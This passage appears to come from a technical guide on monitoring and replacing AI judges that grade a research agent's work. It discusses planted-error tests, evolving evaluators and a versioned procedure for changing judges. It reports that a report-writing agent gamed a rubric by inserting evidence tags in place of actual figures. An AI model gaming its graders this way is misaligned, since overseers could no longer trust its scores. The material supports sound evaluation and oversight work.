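The test also needs unaltered work, because a judge that fails nearly everything would look excellent if tested only on defective sections. A strict judge in the same study passed only about 1% of bad sections, but it also failed about 95% of good ones.

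The research agent's operator could test the judge by planting one error in each of 50 accepted briefs and leaving another 50 unchanged. The test needs little new human grading, so the operator could repeat it every week. But it covers only errors that someone thought to plant. A judge might catch 45 of the 50 planted errors and still miss two thirds of the agent's real faults, so the test cannot replace the random audit.

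### Evaluators that change with the agent

Some researchers improve the evaluator continually, alongside the agent. They argue mainly that a fixed test eventually stops being useful. In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026), AI agents edit their own code and the system keeps the versions that score well. Iacob and colleagues report that long searches stalled when the evaluator stayed fixed, because all the candidates got similar scores. A fixed evaluator also gives agents more time to learn its faults.

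The disadvantage of changing evaluators is that the old and new scores are not comparable, so something else has to stay fixed to show whether an agent has improved.

*Who Grades the Grader?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an evaluator made of small detectors, each of which checks for one kind of fault. As the agent improves, the system adds detectors, removes useless ones and changes how they combine. It selects combinations mainly by how well they match the labels on ten reference examples, five good and five bad. A model assigns these labels by comparing outputs with reference answers. A separate test set stays locked, and the system never learns from it.

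On coding, database queries and report writing, agents trained with this evaluator improved 88% to 110% as much as they did with correct grades or, for reports, the best available rubric. This is weaker evidence for the evaluator than it seems, because agents did just as well on the locked set when the team removed the safeguards that tied the evaluator to the reference examples. Without them, it began to pass 94% to 100% of the reports it graded. Practice was apparently enough to improve the agents, but an operator who used that evaluator to approve reports would have approved almost all of them.

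The report-writing agent also learned to game the rubric, which counted tags marking the evidence for each figure. At the worst point, about 30% of the tags appeared in place of a figure. A separate judge preferred the agent's original reports in 88% of the pairs where it chose a winner. Adding one detector reduced the empty tags to about 1%, but the judge's preference barely changed because its instructions left out that the format required tags. With corrected instructions, it preferred the new reports 77% of the time. The judge had caught a real fault, but it also needed checking, and no people graded the final comparison.

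**A fixed set of labelled examples.** The Red Queen system changes its evaluator only at set checkpoints:

1. It freezes one evaluator, which grades all the agents until the next checkpoint.
2. At the checkpoint, new evaluators compete with the current one on the same labelled examples, such as human grades for mathematical proofs. The system compares cautious estimates of their accuracy, so an evaluator with only a few lucky results is unlikely to win.
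3. If a new evaluator wins, the system erases every score that depended on the old one. It regrades earlier agents only when it needs them.
4. The intervals between checkpoints grow. If each checkpoint comes after twice as many evaluations as the last, the regrading adds at most about twice the original budget.

Erasing the scores made a clear difference. In a comparison run that kept them, the new evaluator hardly changed the ranking of agents.

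If each evaluator's measured accuracy is within *η* of its true accuracy, a replacement chosen for its higher measured accuracy can be at most 2*η* less accurate than the evaluator it replaces. With 200 labelled examples and two evaluators, *η* is about 10 percentage points at 95% confidence, so the replacement could in principle be about 20 percentage points less accurate. Reusing the examples increases the risk of choosing a worse evaluator, as with any hidden test.

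On the coding benchmark DeepSWE, the system's best agent passed 82.1% of unseen tasks, compared with 75.0% for the best agent from a search with a fixed evaluator. This is the strongest result, because the score came from ordinary tests. For scientific papers, average acceptance rose from 21.8% to 38.8% at a similar cost, but all four reviewers were AI systems and one came from the search itself.

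The Red Queen system also made its paper reviewer less lenient towards AI-written papers. The reviewer from the fixed-evaluator search had accepted them at 1.4 to 1.9 times the rate of human-written ones. The Red Queen system rewarded new reviewers for rejecting AI-written papers that an earlier reviewer had accepted, until the acceptance rates for AI-written and human-written papers were similar. Nobody checked whether the rejected papers were bad, so similar rates do not prove that the reviewer became fairer.

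| Approach | What changes | What stays fixed | What remains comparable |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Who Grades the Grader?* | The detectors and how they combine | Ten reference examples and a locked test set | Scores on the locked set |
| *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* | The evaluator, at checkpoints | The labelled examples, and the evaluator between checkpoints | Evaluators' accuracy on the examples, and agents' results on ordinary tests |
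| Monthly human audit | The judge, when the operator replaces it | The raters' criteria and the random draw | The corrected score |

Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that fixed labels limit the evaluator to qualities those labels can measure. A monthly audit is less restrictive because people grade new work and can notice new faults.

### Replacing the judge

After the second month, the research agent's operator should stop using the judge to approve briefs. Until there is a replacement, the operator can report the audit's 58%, with a margin of 6.8 points, and have people read briefs before they go to clients where a mistake would be serious. The replacement then follows these rules:

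1. **Give every version a number.** A version includes the judge's model, prompt, settings and any code around it. Changing any of these creates a new version, and every stored verdict records which version produced it.
2. **Set the acceptance test first.** For example, the new judge must pass at least 90% of good briefs and fail at least 70% of bad ones, with a stated margin of error. The operator measures this on briefs that nobody used to write or adjust the new prompt.
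3. **Run both judges for an overlap period.** Both grade the same month's briefs, and the same 200 human verdicts serve to check them. The new judge makes no decisions until it has passed.
4. **Mark the break in the record.** The operator keeps the old scores for inspection, but does not put them on the same line of a chart as the new ones. To compare an earlier month directly, the new judge has to grade that month's briefs again.
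5. **Keep the agent out of the change.** It cannot propose the new judge, write its prompt, choose the test briefs or decide when the switch happens. An error that the agent can cause, such as a judge timing out, must not trigger a switch either. Someone who isn't responsible for the agent's score approves the replacement.
6. **Keep the old version available.** The operator may need it to investigate a later change, or to return to if the new judge fails. A model provider can withdraw a model, so the operator should also store enough graded briefs to test a substitute.

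An overlap month might give these results:

| | Old judge | New judge |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate on all 2,000 briefs | 85% | 66% |
| Sensitivity | 98% | 95% |
| Specificity | 33% | 75% |
| Pass rate corrected for sensitivity and specificity | 58% | 59% |

Without the overlap, the fall from 85% to 66% would look like a sharp decline in the agent's work. The corrected scores show that the agent performed about the same and that the change of judge accounts for the fall. Corrected scores remain comparable only while the human raters use the same criteria. If the operator revises those criteria, people need to grade some of the same briefs under both the old and new versions, just as the two judges scored some of the same briefs.
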